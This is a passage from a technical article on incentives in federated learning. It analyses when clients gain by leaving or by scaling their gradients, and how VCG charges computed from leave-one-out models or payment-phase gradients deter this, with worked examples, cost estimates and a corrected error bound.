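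A little algebra shows which clients have reason to leave. Write $D_k$ for the distance between client $k$'s data and the pooled data of the *others*. The client's own data are part of the federation's mix, so the distance in the joining bound is only $(1-n_k/n)D_k$. Leaving then has the lower bound whenever

$$D_k > \frac{C}{2n_k}.$$

The more data a client has, the less unusual that data needs to be for leaving to look better than staying. The amount of data the other clients hold does not affect this comparison.

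Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a higher upper limit on loss does not prove a higher loss. They defend the comparison because clients don't know their own distributions. A client may know little more than its sample size and roughly how typical a client it is.

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) warns that training can collapse when clients leave, and proposes a remedy without money. Clients tell the server how useful the model is to them, and the server adjusts their weights to keep them in. A client might increase its weight by understating its satisfaction. Donahue and Kleinberg consider another remedy, which lets each client blend the shared model with its own. With the best blend, joining always beats training alone, but the gain can be very small. In a federation with three clients of 30 samples each,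 a client with 300 samples lowers its error only from 0.0333 to 0.0326. Blending also doesn't stop a client from distorting the shared part.

### What a client gains by scaling its gradients

A client that stays can multiply its gradients by a constant $\gamma>1$, which has the same effect as counting its loss $\gamma$ times. Its effective weight rises from $p_k$ to

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{\gamma p_k}{1+(\gamma-1)p_k},$$

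and everyone else's weight shrinks to make room. Zhang and colleagues obtain the risk bound for this manipulation by putting the new weights into the joining bound. At $\gamma=1$ nothing changes. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the result approaches the bound for leaving, because training then ignores all the other clients. Exaggeration therefore offers a client everything it could get by leaving, and every compromise in between.

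According to these bounds, a small exaggeration helps any client whose data differ from the others'. If weights match data shares, the honest weights minimise the sampling error, so a slight departure from them hardly increases it, while the distance term falls in direct proportion to the weight the client gains. The best $\gamma$ stays finite as long as $D_k$ is below $C/n_k$, which is twice the threshold for leaving. When $D_k$ is between the two thresholds, a client that would leave if it had to be honest does better by staying and exaggerating.

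Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two clients that fit a straight line together, one with 50 samples and the other with 400. Both clients' labels follow $y=-2x+1$ plus noise. The noise has a mean of about zero for the larger client and a shifted mean for the smaller one. With a shift of 0.1, the smaller client does best with a $\gamma$ slightly above one. With a shift of 2, it does best with an infinite $\gamma$, which means training alone. A large enough difference between the clients' data can therefore outweigh the disadvantage of a small sample.

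When the model estimates an average, Chen and Wang's formula from the first section gives the exact effect in the limit of long training. With $K$ clients and a scaling factor of $\gamma$, the client's squared error is multiplied by $\left(\frac{K}{\gamma+K-1}\right)^2$. A client needs $\gamma=K+1$ to halve the distance between the model and the client's own mean, which is 11 in a federation of ten and 1,001 in a federation of a thousand. A single client therefore has less power in a large federation, and any serious attempt to use that power is easier to notice. Early in training, noise in the gradients can hide the effect.

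When one client exaggerates its gradients, some of the other clients can lose while others gain. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients whose losses are lowest at 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, where the loss of the client at 2 rises three times as steeply as the rest. Honest training produces a model of 1.25. If the client at 0 triples its gradients, the model moves to 0.94 and that client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88. The clients at 0.5 and 1 also benefit, but the loss of the client at 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39. In a similar game with many clients, Chakarov and colleagues find that when all clients exaggerate, everyone ends up with a higher error, because the shared estimate becomes both biased and noisier.

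Clients also have an incentive to scale their gradients when training neural networks. In the 2024 experiments, one of three clients did so while the models learned to recognise handwritten characters, predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays and judge the sentiment of tweets. The client benefited from scaling in the first two tasks but only marginally in the third. Chen and Wang repeated the first two tasks with five clients, two of which manipulated their gradients. Without payments, the manipulators gained by scaling, and the models' test accuracy fell.

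Chakarov and colleagues also found that scaling had less effect when the server took the median of the clients' gradients in each coordinate instead of the mean. When the model is a single number and each client reports the value it wants, a median can solve the problem without payments, because no client can pull the median towards its own value by lying. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, show that the total squared error is then at most twice the minimum. For a linear model with $d$ coefficients, however, the best guarantee for any deterministic rule that gives clients no reason to lie is $d+1$ times the minimum. Even if a similar guarantee held for neural networks, it would be useless with millions of parameters.

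Payments avoid this loss of accuracy because the server can still use the model that minimises the global loss. Before federated learning existed, Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, studied what a learning system can achieve without payments when the people who supply its data have a stake in the result. They used VCG payments for the general case.

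### How the charge weighs harm to others

The VCG charge from the first section is the others' weighted loss under the trained model minus their weighted loss under the leave-one-out model, all divided by $p_k$. A client that exaggerates its gradients changes only the trained model, so its charge rises with the net harm this does to the others. In the four-client example, exaggerating would raise the charge of the client at 0 by 1.27, which is the extra loss to the client at 2 minus the gains of the clients at 0.5 and 1. This is nearly twice the 0.68 that the client at 0 gains from a model that fits its data better.

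Because the server weights client $k$'s loss by only $p_k$, the factor $1/p_k$ makes the charge count each unit of harm to client $j$ as $p_j/p_k$ units. If client $k$ has 1 per cent of the weight and client $j$ has 30 per cent, each unit of loss to client $j$ adds 30 units to client $k$'s charge. Small clients therefore pay a higher rate for the harm they cause, but they also move the model very little. With equal weights, every ratio is one, and the charge is the sum of the extra losses to the other clients.

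### Ten clients and one outlier

To illustrate the charge, this example has ten clients with equal weights choose a single number $w$. Each has the loss $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$, where $a$ is the value it prefers. Nine clients prefer 0 and the tenth prefers 10. The numbers and formulas in this example are original calculations, not results from the papers cited.

Honest training gives the average, $w=1$. The tenth client's loss is $\tfrac12\cdot 9^2=40.5$, and the other nine clients lose 0.5 each, or 4.5 in total. Without the tenth client, they would have chosen $w=0$ and lost nothing, so the tenth client's charge is 4.5 and its overall loss is 45. The table shows what happens if it scales its gradients.

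| Scaling factor | Model | Tenth client's own loss | Charge | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sends nothing) | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 (honest) | 1 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 33.47 | 14.88 | 48.35 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 | 72 | 90 |

Without a charge, the client would choose the largest factor it could get away with. With the charge, doubling its gradients improves its own loss by about 7 but costs it more than 10. The overall loss is lowest at a factor of exactly one because

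$$\tfrac12(w-10)^2+9\cdot\tfrac12w^2$$

is the sum of all ten clients' losses, which honest training minimises. The curve is flat near its lowest point, however. A client that exaggerates by 10 per cent is only 0.04 worse off than an honest one, so the charge punishes large distortions severely and small ones hardly at all.

The nine majority clients also owe about 0.06 each, because each pulls the model away from the tenth. The server collects 5 units in total and gives none of it to the nine as compensation, although the tenth client's presence has made all of them worse off.

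### Why the charge shrinks as the federation grows

The same calculation works for any number of clients. If $K$ clients have equal weights, one prefers $a$ and the others prefer $b$ on average, then the charge for that one client is

$$P=\frac{(K-1)(a-b)^2}{2K^2}.$$

Disagreement among the other clients does not affect the result, because it adds the same amount to their losses whether or not this client is present and therefore cancels in the subtraction.

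For large $K$, the charge is roughly $(a-b)^2/(2K)$. The client moves the model by $(a-b)/K$, away from the point where the others' combined loss is lowest. Near that point the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the move harms the others by an average of $(a-b)^2/(2K^2)$ each. The charge is the sum of this harm over the $K-1$ others, so one of the two factors of $K$ roughly cancels. With a gap of 10, the charge falls from 4.5 with ten clients to about 0.5 with a hundred and 0.05 with a thousand.

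The smaller charge still deters exaggeration, because the benefit of exaggerating shrinks too. In a federation of a hundred clients, the outlier would reduce its own loss by 0.97 if it doubled its gradients, but its charge would rise by 1.45. The server's total income stays at about half the variance of the clients' preferred values, because more clients pay the smaller charges.

The pattern extends beyond this example. Zhang and colleagues prove that with equal weights and losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least $\mu$, the leave-one-out model lies within $L_f/(\mu K)$ of the model that everyone trained, where $L_f$ is an upper limit on the clients' gradients. If the curvature of every loss also stays below $L_g$, squaring this distance and adding up the harm gives a charge of at most $L_gL_f^2/(2\mu^2K)$. Regularised logistic regression meets the requirement that losses curve upwards,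 but neural networks do not.

Equal weights matter here too. If the outlier has weight $p$, its charge in the quadratic example becomes

$$P=\tfrac12\,p(1-p)(a-b)^2 .$$

A client with half the total weight and a gap of 10 pays 12.5, whether there is one other client or a thousand. The charge therefore stays substantial for large, unusual clients, which have the most to gain from distorting the model.

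### Whether the charge drives clients away

The quadratic example leaves out the benefit of pooling data. Every client in it could reach a loss of zero by training alone, so it tests only whether clients that have joined will be honest. To decide whether to join at all, a client has to compare its overall loss in the federation, charge included, with its expected loss alone. If the charge reflected losses on new cases, substituting it into this comparison would show that the client prefers to join exactly when

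$$\sum_j p_jE_j(w^o)\;\le\; p_kE_k(w_k^L)+\sum_{j\neq k}p_jE_j(w^o_{-k}).$$

The average loss across all clients must be no higher when everyone trains together than when client $k$ trains alone and the others train without it. The charge thus aligns client $k$'s incentive to join with the benefit to the federation as a whole.

The condition can fail. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example with 5, 5 and 25 samples, the average error weighted by data is 0.73 for the full federation and 0.71 if the large client works alone. Here the charge would give the large client no reason to stay, which is the right result because the average error is lower when it leaves. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a single federation has a lower risk bound than any division into separate groups. Under this assumption, they show that the bound for joining and paying is no higher than the bound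 for training alone, apart from small computational errors.

Their experiment with images of handwritten digits suggests how similar the clients' data need to be. Each of ten clients had a home digit. A fraction $\Delta$ of the images of that digit went to that client, and the rest went to clients at random. With 10,000 training images in total, and after accounting for charges, clients did better in the federation up to a $\Delta$ of about 0.15 and better alone above it. At a $\Delta$ of 0.15, the home digit made up about 24 per cent of a client's images, compared with about 10 per cent if all images were assigned at random.

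## What exact payments cost in training runs and messages

In the ten-client example, each charge took a line of algebra because every client's loss had a known formula. A server that trains a real model has no such formula, so it needs additional training runs and messages to obtain the leave-one-out models.

### A hundred clients and eighty rounds

Computing exact payments for $K$ clients takes $K+1$ training runs, one with everyone and one leaving out each client in turn. If a run lasts $T$ rounds and every participating client uploads in every round, the run with everyone takes $KT$ uploads. Each of the $K$ leave-one-out runs takes $(K-1)T$, so the payments add $K(K-1)T$ uploads. For 100 clients and 80 rounds, training the model takes 8,000 uploads and computing the payments takes another 792,000.

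The table converts this to data for a small model with one million parameters of four bytes each, which makes every upload 4 megabytes.

| | Uploads | Data from all clients | Data from each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with everyone | 8,000 | 32 GB | 0.32 GB |
| 100 leave-one-out runs | 792,000 | 3,168 GB | 31.7 GB |

A phone that uploads at 10 megabits per second would spend about four minutes uploading for training and seven hours uploading to compute the payments. If the model had a billion two-byte parameters, each client would upload 160 GB for training and almost 16 TB for the payments. Clients also have to download the current model before each upload, which roughly doubles the traffic.

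The number of uploads needed for payments grows with the square of the number of clients, so a federation of 1,000 would need about 80 million. Picking a random ten of the hundred clients in each round cuts the uploads to 800 for training and 80,000 for payments, but payments still take 100 times as many uploads as training. The leave-one-out runs are independent, so the server could do them in parallel, but the same phones would have to do all the work. Zhang and colleagues consider $K+1$ optimisations impractical for large federations, where clients may far outnumber the examples each one holds.

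After training, each client must report its loss under the shared model, which all clients trained, and under the 99 leave-one-out models that each exclude another client. This adds only 10,000 numbers. The 100 losses under the shared model would be enough to compute a Groves payment with no free term. *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* uses such a tax, charging each participant the sum of the others' reported costs, and needs no leave-one-out optimisation. But if the average loss were 0.3, each of the hundred clients would owe about 30, and none would join. Almost all the training and communication needed for exact VCG charges therefore goes into computing the free term, which does not affect whether clients report honestly.

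### When choosing the participants is itself hard

So far, each optimisation has been a single training run. This is manageable if losses curve upwards everywhere, because each round then shrinks the gap to the lowest global loss by at least a constant factor. A server that pays rewards also has to choose whose data to accept, and making that choice even once can be hard.

Ten clients can form 1,023 different groups. To learn the value of each group's model, a server could train all 1,023 models and then pick the best group. Solving the leave-one-out problems would require no further training, because the best group without client A is already among the 1,023.

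Combinatorial auctions, in which bidders compete for bundles of different items, raise the same difficulty. Parkes and Ungar (2002), in *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction*, note that finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They also point to tractable special cases and to search methods that are fast on particular kinds of problem. The hardness result concerns the worst case, which a server with thirty clients might never encounter.

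Suppose the learner in federated learning has a finite list of candidate models and has to reach an accuracy target with high probability. Procaccia and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given number of examples is enough is NP-hard in the length of the list, even with a single client. They name this as an obstacle to using VCG directly, since the rule needs the cheapest set of contributions that meets everyone's target.

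Their linear program finds a set of contributions whose cost is at most

$$1+\frac{\ln |\mathcal H|}{\ln(1/\delta)}$$

times the minimum, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of missing the target. With 1,000 candidates and a $\delta$ of 5 per cent, the cost could be 3.3 times the minimum. Each client would have to report how often each pair of candidates disagrees on its data, which makes about half a million numbers. An approximate solution also can't simply replace the optimum in the VCG formula, because truthfulness may be lost, as it was in the faulty auction.

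### What an auctioneer has to learn to fix VCG payments

Training every leave-one-out model to the end might be wasteful, since the formula uses only the resulting losses. Research on auctions offers some guidance on how much information is necessary.

In an iterative auction, the auctioneer announces prices, the bidders reply with the bundles they would buy, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until supply matches demand. The result is a *competitive equilibrium*, in which each bidder gets the bundle it likes best at the prices it faces, and the seller could not earn more from any other allocation. These prices identify the best allocation, but they are often not enough to determine the VCG payments.

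For the payments, Parkes and Ungar introduced *universal competitive equilibrium prices*. These clear the market with all the bidders present, and the same prices also clear it when any one bidder is missing, although the winners may then be different. Mishra and Parkes (2004), in *Ascending Price Vickrey Auctions For General Valuations*, prove that VCG payments can be calculated from equilibrium prices and the allocation if and only if the prices are universal. Bidder $i$, who receives the bundle $X_i$, then pays

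$$p_i(X_i)-\big[R-R_{-i}\big],$$

where $p_i(X_i)$ is the bundle's price, $R$ is the most the seller can earn at the final prices, and $R_{-i}$ is the most it can earn at the same prices without bidder $i$.

One of their examples has two items and three bidders, who value them as follows.

| Bidder | Item 1 | Item 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 4 |

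The best allocation gives item 1 to the first bidder and item 2 to the second. Suppose the first bidder faces a price of 2 for item 1, the second a price of 4 for item 2, and the third a price of 2 for item 2 or 4 for both items. These prices are universal. The seller earns 6 when every bidder is present and 4 if either winner is missing, so each winner gets a discount of 2. The first bidder pays nothing and the second pays 2.

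If the first bidder's price drops to zero, the market with all three bidders still clears, with the same winners. But without the second bidder, the seller would earn 4 by selling both items to the third bidder and only 2 by splitting them, although splitting them creates more value (5 instead of 4). The prices are therefore no longer universal, and the second bidder would pay 4 under the formula, twice the correct payment.

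The auctioneer needs to know how well the other bidders could do without each winner, but not every bidder's exact values. If the first bidder valued item 1 at 30 instead of 3, neither the universal prices nor the payments would change.

In Parkes and Ungar's auction, bidding may therefore have to continue after the best allocation is known, only to determine the payments. The equivalent in federated learning is a *payment phase*, a series of rounds that the server runs after training just to compute payments.

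Some auctions compute VCG payments by keeping a separate set of prices for the case where each bidder is absent. In the VCG extension of *A Bayesian Clearing Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions* (2017), $n$ bidders respond to $n+1$ sets of prices in each round. Mishra and Parkes object that bidders have no reason to take part in bidding that determines only someone else's payment. The same objection applies to federated learning. Each client in the example above makes 7,920 uploads for the leave-one-out runs, and none of them affects its own payment. If computing a gradient takes any effort, the client would rather send something that takes less.

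In *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, Lahaie and Lubin (2025) construct auctions that reach universal prices with a single set of prices. They tested one on a loan auction modelled on Bank of England bidding data. With rising prices, it took no more rounds than an auction that only cleared the market, and bidders answered about a tenth as many questions as in an auction with a separate set of prices for each bidder's absence. With falling prices, it typically took 11 per cent more rounds than the market-clearing auction.

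A single set of prices has to hold more information, though. If $d$ numbers are enough to describe prices that clear the market, the universal prices need $n(n+d)$. The count in federated learning is almost identical, with $K$ leave-one-out models of $d$ parameters each and one loss for every pair of a client and a left-out client. This is only an analogy, because an auction with fewer questions does not give a training method with fewer uploads.

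Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, find that whether a cleverer procedure can avoid the factor of $K$ in auctions depends on what is for sale. With a single item, the payments require no extra communication, because the winner owes the price at which the second-highest bidder drops out. With several units of each good, the payments can require much more communication. For some combinations of bidders, goods and units, no method improves on repeating the whole procedure without each bidder in turn by more than a constant factor.

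### Which communication bounds apply to federated learning

The best-known limits on communication in auctions are more severe, and they apply even to finding the best allocation, before any payments are computed. Nisan and Segal (2004), in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*, prove that any exchange of messages that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. With $L$ different items and no restrictions on what bidders want, this takes a price for each of the $2^L-1$ bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 items. The bound holds even if all the bidders are honest, and because it is a bound on communication, a faster algorithm can't get around it. The amount of communication remains exponential even with diminishing returns, which protect the server's budget in reward auctions. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial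 Auctions* (2019) points out that iterative VCG auctions have the same worst case.

The exponential bound does not apply to federated learning because clients do not bid for bundles. In a reward auction, each client sells only its own data and describes only its own costs. Describing the value of every possible group of clients may well take a billion numbers, but that valuation belongs to the server, so no client has to send it. When the server sets charges, the outcome is one shared model, and a single gradient describes how a client's loss would respond to a small change to the model in any direction.

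The connection between optimal outcomes and prices does carry over. If losses are convex, the gradients from the last round of training are supporting prices. In the example with ten clients, training ends at $w=1$, where the nine majority clients each have a gradient of 1 and the outlier has a gradient of −9. If the server paid each majority client 1 per unit increase in $w$ and charged the outlier 9 per unit, all ten clients would choose $w=1$ for themselves, and the payments would sum to zero.

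These prices aren't universal. Without the outlier, the best model for the other nine is $w=0$, but at a payment of 1 per unit they would still ask for $w=1$. The prices also give the wrong charge. The outlier moves the model from 0 to 1, so it would pay 9 at the final price, but its VCG charge is 4.5. The final price is too high because the harm to the nine, per unit of movement, rises steadily from 0 at $w=0$ to 9 at $w=1$. To calculate the charge, the server has to know how the others' gradients change between the trained model and the leave-one-out model. It can't learn this from one round of gradients at the end of training unless it already knows the shape of the losses.

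Nisan and Segal also show that approximating the optimum can take far less communication than finding it exactly. When all $L$ items are identical, finding the exact optimum takes as much communication as describing one bidder's preferences in full, which requires $L$ numbers. Getting within any fixed percentage of the optimum takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of $L$. Their result concerns the allocation, not the payments.

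### How random training obscures a client's effect

With neural networks, even the full $K+1$ runs may not determine the payments. Training starts from random parameters and usually goes through the data in random order, so the *seed*, the number that determines these random choices, can affect how good the model is. The difference between one run with a client and one run without it therefore reflects both the client's data and the seeds of the two runs.

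Suppose that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt2$, or about 0.28 points. If a client's presence really lowers the others' accuracy by 0.05 points, a single comparison will show an improvement about 43 per cent of the time, which makes the estimated VCG charge negative even though the exact charge never is.

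Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise. With $m$ runs on each side and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. A standard error of 0.02 points requires

$$m=\frac{2\sigma^2}{0.02^2}=\frac{2\times 0.2^2}{0.02^2}=200$$

runs on each side. All the clients can share the 200 runs of the full federation (although an unlucky average there would shift every charge in the same direction), but each client needs its own 200 runs without it. The hundred-client federation now has 20,200 training runs instead of 101, and 160 million uploads instead of 800,000. With the million-parameter model, each phone would be uploading without a break for about two months.

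If clients have equal weights and value accuracy at a fixed price per point, the charge adds up the harm to all 99 other clients, so a standard error of 0.02 in their average accuracy becomes an error of about 2 points in the charge. Measurement also gets harder as the federation grows. In the quadratic example, the average harm to each other client is inversely proportional to the square of the number of clients. If the same were true of a neural network, doubling the number of clients would make this harm four times smaller, and measuring it with the same relative precision would take sixteen times as many runs per client.

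Using the same seeds for the runs with and without a client could reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired results have a correlation of $\rho$, that number is multiplied by $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce 200 runs to 20. The correlation may not be high, because removing a client changes the updates from the first round onwards, and small differences early in training can grow. Starting the payment runs from the trained model, as the next section describes, means the paired runs have more of their training in common.

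Regularised logistic regression avoids the problem if all clients send exact gradients in every round. Its loss has only one lowest point, so every long enough run ends at nearly the same model, whatever the seed. One run per excluded client is then enough, and computing the payments takes 792,000 uploads rather than 158 million.

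## Computing the charges step by step from gradients

Most of those uploads are redundant, because a leave-one-out run that starts from random parameters spends most of its rounds getting near a good model, which the server already has. Zhang and colleagues start each payment run from the trained model instead. In their algorithm, Faithful Federated Learning, clients also don't have to report any losses, because the server computes each charge from the gradients it receives during the run.

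### The algorithm

Training comes first and follows the basic scheme, with every client computing its gradient on all its data in every round. The payment phase then deals with the clients one at a time. Let

$$F_{-k}(w)=\sum_{j\neq k}p_jF_j(w)$$

be the weighted loss of everyone except client $k$. To compute that client's charge, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It sets the payment model $v_0$ equal to the trained model and the charge $P_k$ to zero.
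2. It sends the current payment model $v_t$ to every client except $k$.
3. These clients return their gradients at $v_t$, and the server adds them up with the usual weights to get $g_t=\nabla F_{-k}(v_t)$.
4. It moves the payment model a step downhill, to $v_{t+1}=v_t-\eta g_t$.
5. It multiplies the step by the gradient and adds the result to the charge: $P_k \leftarrow P_k+\frac{1}{p_k}\,g_t\cdot(v_t-v_{t+1})$.
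6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for a planned number of rounds, and then for as long as $\frac{1}{2\mu}\|g_t\|^2$ exceeds $p_k\varepsilon$.

Here $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the clients' losses and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for the payment error. Client $k$ does not take part in the run that computes its own payment, but it does take part in the runs for all other clients.

Step 5 of the published algorithm has the wrong sign. It adds the gradient times $(v_{t+1}-v_t)$. Since $v_{t+1}-v_t$ points downhill, every contribution is negative, and the server would pay clients for the harm they cause. The version above uses the correct sign, as does the proof that the charges satisfy weak budget balance.

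The test in step 6 relies on a standard fact about losses that curve upwards everywhere. If the curvature is at least $m$, a model whose gradient has length $\|g\|$ has a loss at most $\|g\|^2/(2m)$ above the minimum. A small gradient therefore guarantees that little of the charge is missing. The guarantee is slightly weaker than the formula suggests, because the others' weights add up to only $1-p_k$ and the minimum curvature of $F_{-k}$ is $(1-p_k)\mu$. The missing part of the charge can be as large as $\varepsilon/(1-p_k)$, or $1.11\varepsilon$ with ten equal clients. (Zhang and colleagues also need the test for their incentive guarantee, since an inaccurate charge might not discourage manipulation.)

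### Why the steps add up to the charge

A hiker who knows the slope at every point of a path can work out the total descent without knowing the altitude at either end. The same is true of a loss. For any path from $v_0$ to $v_T$,

$$F_{-k}(v_0)-F_{-k}(v_T)=-\int_{v_0}^{v_T}\nabla F_{-k}(v)\cdot dv .$$

For a path from $w^o$ to the leave-one-out model $w^o_{-k}$, the left-hand side divided by $p_k$ is exactly the VCG charge. In step 5, the server approximates the integral by treating the gradient as constant over each step along the path.

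Computing the charges from gradients has an advantage over asking clients for their losses, because a client could send honest gradients and report a false loss, or do the reverse. Chen and Wang raise this objection to Angeli and Manfredi's 2023 gradient-based form of VCG, which requires participants to report the values of their objective functions truthfully. Faithful Federated Learning uses the same messages to update the payment model and to compute the charge.

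If the server sees each client's gradients separately, the method keeps only the absolute level of each client's loss private. The server can apply the same sum to a single client's gradients to find out how much that client's loss changed during the payment run.

### Stopping too early and stepping too far

In the example with ten clients and one outlier, the outlier's exact charge is 4.5. This is how much the nine other clients' total loss falls as the model moves from 1, the result of training, back to 0, the value they prefer.

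Suppose each payment round covers a tenth of the remaining distance. In the first round, the nine clients each report a gradient of 1 and the model moves from 1 to 0.9, so the server adds $9\times0.1=0.9$ to the charge. The nine clients' loss falls by only 0.855, because their gradients shrink during the step. In the second round, the server adds 0.729 and the loss falls by 0.693.

If each round covers a share $s$ of the remaining distance, the charge after $T$ rounds is

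$$4.5\times\frac{1-(1-s)^{2T}}{1-s/2}.$$

The numerator contains the *stopping error*. A server that stops early undercharges because it leaves out the harm between its last payment model and the leave-one-out model. The denominator contains the *step-size error*. A server that uses the starting gradient for a whole step overcharges because the gradient is steepest at the start.

| Share of distance per round | Rounds | Computed charge | Ratio to exact charge | Ratio with averaged gradients |
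|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.16 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.67 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | no limit | 4.74 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After 14 rounds the two errors almost cancel, but the server can't plan for this without knowing how much of the distance each round covers.

The last column shows a simple improvement that is not part of the published algorithm. The server uses the average of the gradients at the two ends of each step instead of the gradient at the start. In this example the gradient falls linearly, so the average gives the exact fall in loss, and only the stopping error remains. The change adds almost no work, because the gradient at the end of one step is also the gradient at the start of the next, and the server already needs the final one for its stopping test. For other smooth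 losses some step-size error remains, but it shrinks with the cube of the step length instead of the square.

With many parameters, the charge can contain both errors at once. Suppose the other clients' loss has 25 times as much curvature in one direction as in another, and the client has caused equal harm in both. A step that covers the whole distance in the steep direction covers only 4 per cent of it in the flat one. After 20 rounds, the server has charged for 200 per cent of the harm in the steep direction and 82 per cent in the flat one, making the total 41 per cent too high. Averaging the gradients would fully correct the charge in the steep direction but leave the total 10 per cent too low. A smaller step would also reduce the overcharge, but it would further slow progress in the flat direction.

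Any error left over from training also affects the payments. If training had stopped at 1.1 instead of 1, the outlier's charge would have been 5.4, or 21 per cent too high. In a federation of a hundred clients, the best model is 0.1, and an error of the same size would multiply the charge by four. Training must therefore be more precise in a larger federation, and the number of training rounds that Zhang and colleagues require grows with the logarithm of $K$.

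### What the published error bound covers

Zhang and colleagues give the following bound on the payment error after $T$ rounds:

$$\big|P_k-P_k^{\mathrm{VCG}}\big|\le\frac{1-p_k}{p_k}\,L_gL_f^2\,(T+1)\,\eta^2 .$$

As before, $L_g$ is the maximum curvature of the clients' losses and $L_f$ is an upper limit on the length of their gradients. The bound has the form expected for the step-size error, because a step is at most about $\eta L_f$ long and the gradient changes by at most $L_g$ times that length over the step. Multiplying this change by the step length gives an error proportional to $L_gL_f^2\eta^2$ per round.

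The formula has no term for the stopping error, so it can't hold for every number of rounds. If each round in the outlier example covers only a thousandth of the remaining distance and the server stops after ten rounds, it charges a total of 0.09 instead of 4.5. With $L_g=1$ and $L_f=10$, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.012, but the actual error is 4.41. The payment approaches the exact charge as the step size goes to zero only if the number of rounds increases enough to compensate. A complete bound would add the stopping error, which the test in step 6 keeps to about $\varepsilon$.

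The main theorem allots half of the tolerance to each of the two errors. It assumes equal weights and uses the earlier result that the trained model $w^o$ is at most $L_f/(\mu K)$ away from each leave-one-out model. This bound holds because the other participants' weighted gradients sum to zero at the leave-one-out model, so the gradient of the global loss there is $\nabla F_k/K$, whose length is at most $L_f/K$. The gradient of the global loss grows by at least $\mu$ per unit of distance from $w^o$, so dividing $L_f/K$ by $\mu$ gives the bound.

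If training stops within $\theta/K$ of $w^o$, the payment run starts at most $(L_f+\theta\mu)/(\mu K)$ from its goal. The part of the charge still to be collected is then at most

$$\frac{L_g(L_f+\theta\mu)^2}{2\mu^2K}.$$

Zhang and colleagues multiply this amount by $1-\mu/L_g$ for every payment round. To bring it down to $\varepsilon/2$, each client's payment run needs

$$T_2=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{L_g(L_f+\theta\mu)^2}{\mu^2K\varepsilon}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{L_g}{L_g-\mu}\right)}\right\rceil$$

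rounds, or none if the formula gives a negative number. For the step-size error, they set $\eta=1/(KL_g)$ and use the bound above. It stays below $\varepsilon/2$ as long as $T_2$ is no larger than about $L_g\varepsilon K/(2L_f^2)$, which holds when the federation is large enough.

These two halves are incompatible, because the loss falls at the stated rate if the step size is about $1/L_g$, but the theorem uses a step size $K$ times smaller. In the outlier example, where $\mu=L_g$, the stated rate implies that one round is enough. With the theorem's step size, one round covers 9 per cent of the distance and collects 18 per cent of the charge. With a hundred clients, these figures fall to 1 per cent and 2 per cent.

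The rate would be right if the server added up the gradients without weights, because the sum would then be $K$ times larger. But the steps would also be $K$ times longer, and the error bound would no longer apply. The charges collected in one round would be 1.80 times the exact charge with ten clients and 1.98 times with a hundred. Using a step size of $1/L_g$ in the published bound doesn't help either, because the bound then grows in proportion to $K$.

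### A version of the argument that works

The conclusion survives because the published bound is too pessimistic about the gradients. It allows the others' weighted gradient to be almost as long as $L_f$ at every step. At the trained model, however, the gradients of all the clients cancel, so that

$$\nabla F_{-k}(w^o)=-p_k\nabla F_k(w^o).$$

With equal weights, the first gradient of the payment run therefore has norm at most $L_f/K$. Even with a step size of $1/L_g$, the first step has length of order $1/K$, and no later step is longer.

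This leads to a bound that is not in the paper but follows from its assumptions. For any step size up to $1/L_g$, the fall in the others' loss during one round satisfies

$$\eta\|g_t\|^2\Big(1-\frac{\eta L_g}{2}\Big)\;\le\;F_{-k}(v_t)-F_{-k}(v_{t+1})\;\le\;\eta\|g_t\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side is what the server adds to the charge, before dividing by $p_k$. The second inequality holds because the loss curves upwards, so the server never charges less than the actual fall in the loss. The first holds because the curvature is at most $L_g$, which limits the overcharge. With a step size of $1/L_g$, the server charges at most twice the actual fall, and with a step size of $0.1/L_g$, at most about 5 per cent too much. These limits apply to the whole payment run, however many rounds it has.

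The exact charge is itself small in a large federation. Applying the fact behind the stopping test to the first gradient gives

$$P_k^{\mathrm{VCG}}\le\frac{L_f^2}{2\mu(K-1)},$$

and the step-size error can't exceed this amount. For any fixed tolerance, both errors are therefore small enough once $K$ is large. The server has to weight the gradients as usual and use a step size of about $1/L_g$, and the published number of rounds is then roughly right.

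The repaired version is also stronger than the original theorem. It bounds the step-size error by a fraction of the charge, while the original theorem bounds it only by a fixed amount. The difference matters when the charges are small.

### What "constant total work" means

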